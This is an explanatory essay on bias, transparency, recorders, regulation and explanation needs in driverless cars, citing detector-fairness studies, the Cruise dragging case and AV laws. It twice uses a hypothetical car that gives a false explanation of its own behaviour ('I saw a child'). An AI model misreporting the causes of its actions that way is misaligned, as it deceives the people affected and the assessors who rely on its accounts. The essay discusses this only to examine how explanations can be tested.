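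A biased system can pass a fairness test if the sample is small. In rain, three of the four detectors designed specifically for pedestrians no longer had a statistically significant age gap, and Li and colleagues suggest that rain may slightly reduce bias. But the average gap across all eight detectors was 21.6 percentage points in rain and 21.3 in dry weather. The miss rates for children in rain are all multiples of 5 per cent, which suggests that there were only about 20 children, so few that even a large gap can fail to reach significance.

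Ferrara proposes adapting the statistical test to the size of the group and calculating the smallest gap the test could have detected. Some groups fall into what Ferrara calls a "no-power zone", where the data can't show unfairness even if it exists. An inspector should report results for these groups as inconclusive.

Fairness checks may compare the wrong groups of people. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) compares pedestrians by posture instead of age or skin tone, using eight detectors and nearly 195,000 images of pedestrians from 31 European cities. The miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people standing with their legs together than for people in a walking stance, and 6.3 points higher for people seen from the side, as a car sees someone crossing in front of it, than for people seen from behind. Hiding a hip, knee or ankle raised the miss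 rate by 21 points on average, compared with about 5 for an eye, ear or nose. People whose legs are hidden behind a parked car are therefore especially easy to miss, though no discrimination law treats them as a group.

Khoshkdahan and colleagues also varied the confidence threshold a detection had to meet to count. For one detector, F2DNet, the gap between people standing and walking was 2.9 points at a threshold of 0.25 and 10.8 points at 0.75. If a requirement limited the gap to 5 points without specifying the threshold, the same software would pass at 0.25 and fail at 0.75.

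Just Auto's *driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians* points out that none of the detectors Li and colleagues tested belonged to a driverless-car company. According to the article, one of the researchers told *New Scientist* that companies build on existing open-source models, so their systems "must also have similar issues". That is too confident, because Waymo's cars, for instance, combine cameras with radar and lidar, and can follow a person over many frames instead of judging one photograph. But an outsider can't show that the companies' detectors are better either, unless a regulator makes the companies run the test and publish the results.

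### Giving way equally

A car can detect every pedestrian and still stop more readily for some than for others, as human drivers do. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite a US study in which Black pedestrians waited about 32 per cent longer than white ones for drivers to let them cross. They tested whether language models that researchers use to guide cars' decisions have similar biases.

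One test of models that read text used 3,157 written descriptions of a pedestrian about to cross and changed only the pedestrian's personal characteristics. Qwen-3, a small model, chose to stop 92 per cent of the time when the text gave no gender, but only 61 per cent of the time for a woman. It stopped about 10 per cent of the time for a pedestrian described as paralysed. GPT-4o, which is larger and better known, nearly always stopped, with differences of around half a percentage point.

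Varying one characteristic at a time is harder in photographs, so Yoldas and colleagues asked each image model whether the pedestrian meant to cross and whether the car had to stop for her to cross safely. They kept the images where both answers were yes, and compared the model's stopping decisions with its own estimates of the pedestrian's characteristics. Qwen-2.5-VL stopped for 7 per cent of pedestrians it classed as fair-skinned and for none it classed as having the darkest skin. SPHINX had the opposite tendency, stopping for 20 per cent of those it classed as Black and 10 per cent of those it classed as white.

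The second method is weaker, as the researchers acknowledge, because the backgrounds may differ along with the people. A model that stops for so few of the pedestrians it has just judged it should stop for is also unfit to drive, regardless of fairness. These were mostly small models answering one-word questions about still scenes, so the percentages don't describe any car in service. The first method is still valuable because it could work on a real car's software if the company or a regulator used a simulator to change only the pedestrian.

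GPT-4o refused to guess pedestrians' ethnicity or gender from images, so the researchers had to leave the model out of the image test. The refusal is a safeguard against misuse, but it also prevented the researchers from checking the model for bias.

Equal overall stopping rates wouldn't show that a car treats every group fairly. Ferrara describes systems that favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the effects cancel out. A car might wait longer than necessary for wheelchair users at wide crossings and cut in front of them at narrow ones. Their treatment would look fair on average, even though the car treated them unfairly at every narrow crossing.

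### Levels of transparency

IEEE, an international association of engineers, approved a standard for the transparency of autonomous systems in 2021. IEEE 7001 divides the people who need information into five groups: users, the general public, bodies that certify safety, accident investigators, and expert advisers in legal proceedings. Each group has its own scale from 0 to 5. For users, the levels are roughly these:

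| Level | What a user gets |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual with the general principles of operation and example situations |
| 2 | Interactive training, with simulated situations to practise on |
| 3 | On request, a brief and immediate explanation of what the system just did |
| 4 | On request, a brief and immediate explanation of what it would do in a given situation |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and circumstances |

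For investigators, the levels depend on what the system records. The more demanding levels require it to record its decisions and the reasons for them, as well as sensor data.

A company should therefore not advertise a single transparency score. A fleet might reach level 3 for its passengers and level 4 for investigators but remain at level 0 for the general public. The woman with the broken leg was a pedestrian, so the first two scores would have helped her little on the night of the collision. The standard also does not specify which level a particular vehicle should reach. Someone else has to decide that, based on how much harm the vehicle could do.

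Aler Tubella, Theodorou and Nieves (2021) observe in *Interrogating the Black Box* that varying the requirements by recipient is a way around obstacles such as cost, trade secrets and privacy. For example, an investigator can receive confidential logs that a company would never show a passenger. They add that varying the requirements doesn't solve the technical problem of getting intelligible information out of an opaque system.

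An assessor can check most of the lower levels by inspection, such as by looking for example situations in the manual. Level 3 is harder to check because IEEE 7001 defines transparency as passing on information that is honest and relevant to the causes of the system's behaviour. The grey car immediately answers "I saw a child" in plain words, so an assessor who only pressed the button would award it level 3, even though the car doesn't meet the standard's definition.

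### Testing an explanation

Levels 3 to 5 for users are really about explainability. A standard can require that an explanation exist, arrive in time, be faithful and be understood by its audience. For example, it could require that a passenger be able to obtain an explanation within five seconds of an unexpected stop, and that the explanation name what caused the stop in words that most adults understand.

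An assessor could test this on a closed track. She would stage several stops with known causes and add decoys, such as an unrelated traffic cone. She would use a stopwatch to determine whether each explanation came in time, then rerun the scene without the named factor to help show whether it was the real cause.

Checking whether an explanation helps people understand the car requires testing it on people. Suppose 100 passengers watch the car slow beside a van, and half of them get the explanation. The assessor then asks everyone what the car would do if a hedge hid the kerb, and what it would do if nothing did. If 41 of the 50 who got the explanation predict both correctly, compared with 27 of the other 50, the explanation has taught people something about the car, which asking them how satisfied they were would not show.

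The test also depends on who the explanation is for. A family living under a drone's route has no operator's screen to consult, so a requirement might be that they can read the aircraft's registration from the ground, enter it on a website and receive the reason for a low pass within a week. An assessor could test this by following the same steps from a garden under the route.

An assessor can also check a general explanation, such as a company's claim that its cars slow down wherever a parked vehicle hides the kerb. *Interrogating the Black Box* proposes software for this kind of inquiry, with one program questioning another:

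1. People write the policy as a rule. The paper's example is a film recommender: if someone enters an independent action film directed by a woman, the ten films it recommends must cover at least ten genres.
2. An "investigator" program puts particular cases to the system. Each answer becomes an argument that the system did or did not do what the rule requires in that case.
3. People define which cases count as similar. If the system follows the rule in one case and breaks it in a similar one, the two arguments attack each other.
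4. An acceptance procedure, which people also choose, decides whether the arguments that survive support the claim that the system consistently follows the rule.

Checking the average rate at which the car slows would be simpler than the dialogue, but less informative. Suppose the car slows beside 90 of 100 parked vans, and the ten failures all happen at dusk, each in a scene almost identical to one in which the car did slow. The car would still meet a 90 per cent requirement. The dialogue would expose these contradictions, which suggest that the company's explanation leaves something out. But the dialogue depends heavily on the definition of similarity. If somebody decides that scenes at dusk are never similar to scenes in daylight, it would no longer find these contradictions.

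### Recorders and the people who hold them

Design requirements for accountability include a named company for every vehicle, a record of who approved each software version, and data that survive a crash. An inspector could test these requirements by picking a trip at random and giving the company 24 hours to produce the log and name the manager who approved the software.

Many ordinary cars carry an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of speed, braking and similar data around a crash. A driverless car needs to record more, because this data would show that the car was doing 50 km/h when the woman stepped out, but not whether the software had registered the van.

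In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot and autonomous system carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. The box would continuously record sensor data and relevant parts of the system's internal state, so that investigators could find out what happened and why.

The proposal works best if the system's internal state is readable, as in a modular planner. It is also useful for a network trained end to end, because an investigator would have to replay the scene with changes and can replay only what the box has saved. The proposal also requires storing footage of everyone the vehicle passes, and somebody has to control access to that footage.

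A collision in San Francisco shows why it matters who controls the record. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) beneath it.

The car's data were good enough to explain this. Engineers whom Cruise hired to investigate found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car was designed to pull over after one. "The car pulled over because it registered a side impact" would have been a faithful explanation and would have shown what needed fixing.

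Cruise's account to the authorities was less complete. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that at a meeting the next day, Cruise showed video only up to the car's first stop, and that the department learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise replied that it had played the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to review its conduct concluded that employees had meant to show the full video, but internet problems had probably interfered. Nobody from Cruise told the regulators aloud that the car had dragged the woman, although more than 100 employees knew.

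The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay the US road safety regulator a $1.5 million penalty over crash reports that omitted the dragging. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that year that it had submitted a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

The car's recorder worked, but Cruise chose which part of the record to talk about, so a better recorder wouldn't have prevented any of this. The car would have met a requirement that "the vehicle shall record every collision", even though the people entitled to an account didn't get one. The rule should instead require the complete record of a serious collision to go directly to the regulator, within a fixed time and without the company's editing. The authorities eventually held Cruise to account, but partly because another agency happened to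 tell them what the video showed.

### The law at the end of 2026

Laws on automated vehicles differ in what they demand. Some state a value or a norm, some require documents, and some prescribe a test.

Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, comes closest to writing a moral principle into law. Section 1e requires an autonomous vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system that gives the highest priority to protecting human life. If danger to human lives is unavoidable, the system must not weigh those lives by personal characteristics. This rules out the preferences that participants in the Moral Machine experiment showed for sparing the young and people of high status.

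The German rule states a norm, but the section prescribes no test for it. For a hand-written planner, documentation might be enough, because an engineer could show that it has no term for age. A learned network can treat people differently without any such term, as Qwen-3 did, so an inspector would have to vary the pedestrians and compare the outputs. The rule also covers only unavoidable danger to life, so a car that makes some people wait longer at the kerb could comply. A detector that misses five times as many children as adults could also comply, because it doesn't weigh anybody's age.

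Section 1g also requires the vehicle's keeper to store data such as position and speed on certain occasions, including accidents and near-accidents.

United Nations vehicle regulations, which bind the countries that apply them but not the United States, rely more on tests. Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep their lane automatically on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a driver available to take over. Among other things, the car must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in front of it at up to 5 km/h. The pedestrian in this test is unobstructed, so a car could pass without allowing for someone hidden behind a van. The regulation also requires documents for a safety audit and a recorder that logs when the automated system was in control.

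In January 2026, a UN working party approved the draft of a broader regulation on automated driving systems that also covers vehicles without drivers. A manufacturer must operate an audited safety management system and present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. Authorities check the argument with track and road trials, and the manufacturer must keep monitoring and reporting after the vehicles enter service. This approach suits software that changes, but a safety case supports only the claims it contains. For example, if the safety case doesn't claim that the car detects children as reliably as adults, the manufacturer doesn't have to produce evidence that it does.

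The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 starts from the value of safety. Ministers must publish a statement of safety principles, which aims to ensure that automated vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and that roads in Great Britain will be safer as a result. The Act's "self-driving test" is a legal criterion, not a trial on a track. A vehicle satisfies it if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally, which officials assess by taking the principles into account. The government has planned to bring the full system into operation in the second half of 2027.

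Neither aim covers how safety is distributed. In the city imagined earlier, a driverless fleet would cut pedestrian injuries from 100 a year to 40. If injuries to children rose from 10 to 20 within those totals, the roads would be much safer overall but twice as dangerous for children. Ministers could address this in their principles, but the Act's two aims don't require them to.

The Act is more exact about accountability. Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", normally a company, that is responsible for how the vehicle drives. Withholding safety information from the authorities, or giving them false information, can be a crime, and the offence is more serious if connected with a death or serious injury. The Act also provides for inspectors to investigate what went wrong in an incident, without assigning blame. A company that let a video play over a bad connection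 and never mentioned the dragging would have to persuade a British court that it hadn't withheld information.

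## How meeting these values creates new needs for explanation

Suppose a company's driverless cars pass every check an inspector can devise. The detector's miss rate is at most 2 percentage points higher for children than for adults. The company releases its logs, explains each collision to the people involved, and names the manager who approved the software. All of this gives the woman with the broken leg more to ask about.

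An explanation need is a question that a particular person has about a system and has reason to want answered. The claim is that when a company makes a system comply with a value, the compliance itself creates new explanation needs. Complying produces things such as limits, documents and approvals, and somebody could have chosen each of them differently.

### One new question for each value

Once the company sets a limit on how unfair its detector can be, parents can ask why it chose that limit. The company's rule allows a gap of 2 percentage points, so if the detector misses 1 per cent of adults, it can miss up to 3 per cent of children, or 20 more in every 1,000. Parents had reason to complain about the gap before anyone measured it, but they couldn't ask why 2 points was tolerable until the company had declared that it was.

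To be transparent, the company gives the injured woman a log. One line contains a label she doesn't recognise and the number 0.005, and the company has blacked out the next six lines. She now wants to know what the number means and why the company hid those lines.

Because the car's decisions must be explainable, she gets a letter saying that its software rated it very unlikely that anyone was behind the van. The investigator's version adds that the software put the chance at 0.5 per cent and gave protecting life 100 times as much weight as keeping traffic moving. If she sees both, she will want to know why her letter left out the weighting. There may be a good reason, since *From Quality Properties to Practice* (2026) notes that engineers, end users and legal professionals often need different explanations.

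With accountability, she knows which manager approved a weight of 100. She can now ask why the manager approved it and who gave the manager the authority to decide.

Her questions about the blacked-out lines and the wording of her letter are new, because neither had any part in the collision. Her question about the 100 is part of the old question, "Why did the car hit me?", because the 100 helped to cause the collision whether or not anyone told her about it. She can now state that old complaint precisely. Neither kind of question is a reason not to comply.

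A similar problem arises in banking. A former group of European data protection regulators suggested that lenders tell applicants that they regularly test their credit scoring for fairness. Tsakalakis, Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues (2024), in *A Typology of Explanations for Explainability-by-Design*, left this statement out of their sample letters because they thought it meant little without information that would let applicants check it. An applicant who was refused a loan would want to know what the tests were and how the bank did on them.

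### Designing explanations in advance

Explainability-by-design is a method for anticipating such questions. Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design*, model it on "privacy by design", so engineers build explanations into a system from the start instead of adding them after complaints. It has three phases:

1. Requirement analysis. A "legal engineer", who has legal training and a solid understanding of technology, goes through the laws, official guidance and company policies that apply, and lists the explanations that the company must or should give.
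2. Technical design. Data engineers build software that generates those explanations.
3. Validation. The people concerned judge whether the explanations suit their audience and purpose.

In the first phase, the legal engineer describes each explanation along nine dimensions. The last column of the table applies them to the injured woman's letter, assuming the company's permit requires such a letter.

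| Dimension | What it settles | The woman's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Law, official guidance or internal policy | The permit |
| Timing | Before or after the event it explains | After |
| Autonomy | Whether the company waits for a request | Sent without a request |
| Trigger | What sets it off | A collision |
| Content | The minimum information, and what is personal or confidential | The estimate and the weights, but nothing about the passenger |
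| Scope | One case or every case | This collision only |
| Goal | What the reader should be able to understand or do | Understand the reasons and contest them |
| Recipient | Someone inside or outside the company | The injured person |
| Criticality | Mandatory or recommended | Mandatory |

Tsakalakis and colleagues developed the typology with partners in finance and education, using loan applications and school places as test cases. They grouped the requirements they found in the rules, compared the groups with the research literature, and revised them until another round added nothing new.

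The school case shows how a legal rule leads to a letter of explanation. In England, an authority that refuses a child a school place must tell the parents why, and how and by when they can appeal. The legal engineer split this into two requirements, one for reasons and one for appeals. Southampton's admissions team added a third, to explain what happens if the parents accept the place offered. The sample letter tells the parents of a boy called Chris that he qualified for Bassett Green Primary only under its fifth criterion, distance from the school. He ranked 33rd on that criterion, and the school admitted only the first 18. The letter then lists how many children the school admitted under each criterion.

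To generate such letters, data engineers first design an audit trail, which records the data, people and steps behind each decision. They then write queries that fetch the relevant facts, build sentence templates to hold them, and install the software. Huynh and colleagues chose templates over a language model because the model might produce false text. The templates can also adapt to the reader, so that a bank's customer reads about "your credit score" and its staff read about "the borrower's credit score". For the school letters, the engineering took about two hours per sentence.

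The sample letter shows how meeting these values raises new questions. Bassett Green has 175 places, but the numbers in the breakdown add up to 185. The letter is only a mock-up, but parents who found such a discrepancy in a real one would be right to demand an explanation, and they would not have had that question if they had only been told that they had no place.

The loan case provides a real example of the woman's question about the two letters. The sample letter to the applicant mentions three late payments, and the version for the bank's staff adds that the applicant scored 715 and needed 750. Tsakalakis and colleagues acknowledge that applicants would probably need more information, including the weights of the factors behind the decision, which the audit trail had not recorded.

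Validation was the least developed part of the work. Huynh and colleagues report very positive feedback from eight people at a credit agency and four on a school admissions team, all of whom give explanations or handle enquiries about them. The test would have been harder if it had included people a bank had turned down.

If the car runs on an end-to-end network, the woman could learn from an audit trail who approved the software long before anyone could tell her why the car kept its speed.

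### What people ask

A method that starts from laws and policies can miss questions they don't cover, so researchers in requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out what a system has to do, have also started from users.

*Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (Unterbusch, Sadeghi et al., 2023) defines an explanation need as a knowledge gap that a user intends to close. One researcher read 1,730 reviews of eight apps and marked 130 as expressing such a need. Two others checked these, and 77 remained after several rounds of discussion. The resulting taxonomy separates primary concerns, where the user lacks only knowledge, from secondary concerns, where something else is wrong that an explanation can't fix. "How do you edit from this app???" is a primary concern. If the crosswalk car undervalues pedestrians, the woman's need for an explanation is secondary, because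 she will still have a complaint after she understands the reason.

People who write app reviews may be unusually frustrated. Droste, Deters and colleagues (2024), in *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems*, instead asked 84 people what had confused or frustrated them in the three programs they had used most recently. They worded the question this way because people tend to say yes when asked whether they would like an explanation. Three researchers sorted the answers and found 315 explanation needs. Half were about how to use the software, and 30 per cent about its behaviour. The rest concerned specialised knowledge (9 per cent), privacy and security (7 per cent) and interface design (3.5 per cent). Fewer than 5 per cent concerned an algorithm or its output, the usual subject of research on explainable AI.

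Those were mostly everyday programs such as e-mail and messaging apps. Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025), in *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, studied driverless cars. They showed 17 people six 30-second videos, two of ordinary driving, two of near-crashes and two of crashes. Human drivers had been at the wheel, but the participants believed the car was driving itself. The participants then typed more than 300 questions to the car, and a researcher secretly wrote the replies.

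| What the questions were for | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding trust after an incident | 23.9% | "Was anyone hurt?" |
| Learning what the car can do and how it works | 23.3% | "How often can you detect road signs?" |
| Checking a theory about what happened | 18.5% | "Did the rain affect your braking ability?" |
| Challenging a decision | 18.5% | "What made you think it was safe to go over the speed limit?" |
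| Learning about the surroundings and the car's condition | 15.5% | "Are your sensors working?" |

Answers led to more questions, on average three or four for each main question. One participant asked why the car had moved into the centre lane and learned that it was avoiding a vehicle behind. The participant then asked why the car had expected that vehicle to hit it, and whether it could have used the right lane instead. Another participant, who had apparently heard that the car was busy communicating with a server, asked why this took priority over what was happening outside.

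None of the five categories covers who approved the software. The participants were playing passengers, and nobody had told them about any approval. People can't ask about a decision they have never heard of, so surveys of this kind will miss many of the questions that compliance creates.

A second study by Molaei and colleagues supports this point. They showed 83 people near-crashes and crashes, then tested how well they understood what had happened. The median score was 57 for people who got no explanation, 58 for those who had only a chatbot to question, and 65 for those who read a written account, with or without the chatbot. Only 42 per cent of the questions in the chatbot-only group were about the event on the screen. The chatbot used an early language model that often got general questions about self-driving wrong, so a current one would do better on those. But about 95 per cent of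 its answers about the events were already correct. Since a better model still wouldn't explain the parts of an event that people didn't ask about, a company should offer an account first and then invite questions.

### When an explanation gets in the way

People don't want an explanation of everything. In *To Explain or Not to Explain*, an early study, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) asked 18 people to rate from 1 to 10 how much 38 driving clips needed explaining. Average ratings ranged from 2.3 to 8.2. Participants tended to agree about near-crashes but disagreed widely about ordinary events, such as a car gradually speeding up.

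Hamid, Li and Liang (2026), in *When2Talk*, tested what happens when a car says less. They put 41 people in a virtual-reality car that either announced every event immediately or chose between speaking, waiting and staying silent. When a pedestrian crossed in front of passengers who were already watching the road, silence lowered their rating for interruption from 3.7 to 1.5 on a seven-point scale, but also lowered their rating for usefulness from 4.7 to 2.4. Some participants wanted confirmation that the car had noticed what they had. Waiting worked better in other cases. For example, passengers watching a video found a message about a blocked drop-off point less disruptive when the car delayed it by 20 seconds, and rated it about as useful.

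Overall trust was almost identical under the two policies. In *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments* (2026), more information raised trust only up to a point, with averages of 3.1 when the vehicle gave little information and just over 3.9 for both medium and high amounts. These results qualify the survey in *What's Happening* (2025), where 27 of 30 people expected to trust a driverless car significantly more if it explained its actions.

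Detailed explanations can also reveal mistakes. In *A Transparency Paradox*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) took 39 people on three simulated rides. On the first, the car's explanations were vague, mentioning only "vehicles" and "road users". On the other two, they were specific enough to reveal perception errors, such as calling a pedestrian a cyclist. One explanation in 22 was wrong on the second ride, and half were wrong on the third. The errors never affected the driving. Average anxiety was 2.8 out of 7 on the first two rides and 3.9 on the third, so the errors, rather than the detail, seem to have bothered passengers.

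The passengers had no way of knowing that the errors were harmless, and in a real car they might not be, so their anxiety doesn't justify keeping explanations vague. If a company reveals that its car confuses pedestrians with cyclists, it should also explain why this doesn't affect the braking, and if it can't, the passengers' anxiety is reasonable.

### Privacy and trade secrets

Some explanations reveal information about other people. In *Requirements for cross-cutting qualities*, Groen, Deters and colleagues combined Droste and colleagues' taxonomy with a taxonomy of privacy needs and found nine links between the two. They distinguished people whose data a system holds from organisations that process the data, and noted that their needs can conflict.

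At the crosswalk, the needs of two people outside the company could also conflict. Suppose the car kept its speed partly because its passenger was late for an appointment at a cancer clinic. The woman has reason to ask what the software weighed against her safety, and the passenger has reason to keep his illness private. Tsakalakis and colleagues' typology allows replacing personal details with general ones, so the company could tell her that the passenger was late and how much weight the software gave each second of delay. That would be enough, because her complaint is about that weight and doesn't depend on why he was travelling.

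General figures can still reveal who people are when the numbers are small. The sample school letter reports that Oakwood Primary, the school that offered Chris a place, admitted eight children in public care. If it had admitted only one, other parents might have worked out who that child was.

Tsakalakis and colleagues' partners also wanted to protect trade secrets. This is a weak reason to hide the weight of 100, a single number that helps determine how much danger pedestrians face, but a better reason to withhold a network's millions of parameters, which the woman couldn't interpret anyway. Secrecy is harder to judge when an expert would need the secret material to check whether the company's explanation is true.

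An independent body can examine that material on her behalf. The European Union's Court of Justice took this approach in February 2025, in the case of a customer who was refused a phone contract after an automated credit check. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the customer may see. The ruling concerns decisions based on personal data, so it may not cover a car's braking. But a transport regulator, which doesn't profit from hiding the information, could use the same procedure and tell the woman why six lines of the log are missing.

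### Where the questions stop

Each answer the woman gets seems to lead to another question. The car kept its speed because the chance of a pedestrian was 0.5 per cent and the weight was 100. The weight was 100 because the manager approved it. The manager approved it because it matched a survey, and somebody chose that survey. This suggests an argument that explaining can never be finished:

1. The company owes the woman an explanation of the car's decision.
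2. Every explanation rests on some further choice.
3. If the company owes her an explanation of a decision, it also owes her an explanation of the choices behind it.
4. So the company always owes her another explanation.

If the argument worked, no company could fulfil its duty to explain, and some would use this as an excuse not to try.

Premise 3 is too strong. The woman can understand why the car kept its speed without knowing why anyone chose a weight of 100, much as an engineer can establish that a bridge fell because a bolt broke before finding out why the bolt was weak. But if nobody can defend the weight, the company hasn't justified keeping the speed, so she has reason to ask about it. She has reason to keep asking only while an answer could affect whether the company wronged her or what it should do now. The company's reason for picking one polling firm over another probably couldn't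 affect either.

The questions also become easier to answer. The company would have to answer "Why did the car keep its speed?" separately for every trip, but it can publish a single answer to "Why 100?" because that answer is the same for every car running that software.

The company still needs to know when it may stop explaining. One proposal is to stop once it has answered the person's question. This fits the idea of an explanation need, and people do stop asking questions in practice. In Molaei and colleagues' second study, participants with a chatbot typically asked about three questions per video. But they had nothing at stake, and people can also stop because they are tired or because a false answer satisfied them. The grey car's false answer, "I saw a child", would end most conversations. The answer must therefore be true as well as satisfying, and some people will fully understand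 a true answer and still reject it.

Another proposal is to stop explaining at a decision that the public has authorised. Suppose a regulator had held public hearings and ruled that cars must slow down whenever the chance of a hidden pedestrian is above 1 per cent. The company could say that it followed the rule, which would answer the woman's complaint that a private firm had decided how much danger she should face. She could still ask why the limit is 1 per cent, but she would have to ask the regulator. Public authority doesn't guarantee a good answer, since a majority could approve a limit that mostly endangers people it doesn't care about. And no regulator will decide how every letter is worded or what every line in a log means.

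The last proposal is to stop at a named person who answers for the choice. This works even where no public body has decided anything. But a name doesn't explain the choice, and "because I decided" would tell the woman nothing. The advantage is that a bad answer can have consequences for someone who can change the weight. The company must therefore name somebody with real authority over it, not a junior engineer who typed in the number.

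The proposals are compatible, and a company needs all of them. Most people will be satisfied with a true answer to the question they asked. If the woman understands the answer but objects to the level of risk, the company should be able to point to a public decision about that level. A named manager should answer for the choices that no public decision covers, including the choice of what to tell her. If the manager can't defend the 100, further explanation won't help, and the company should change the number.
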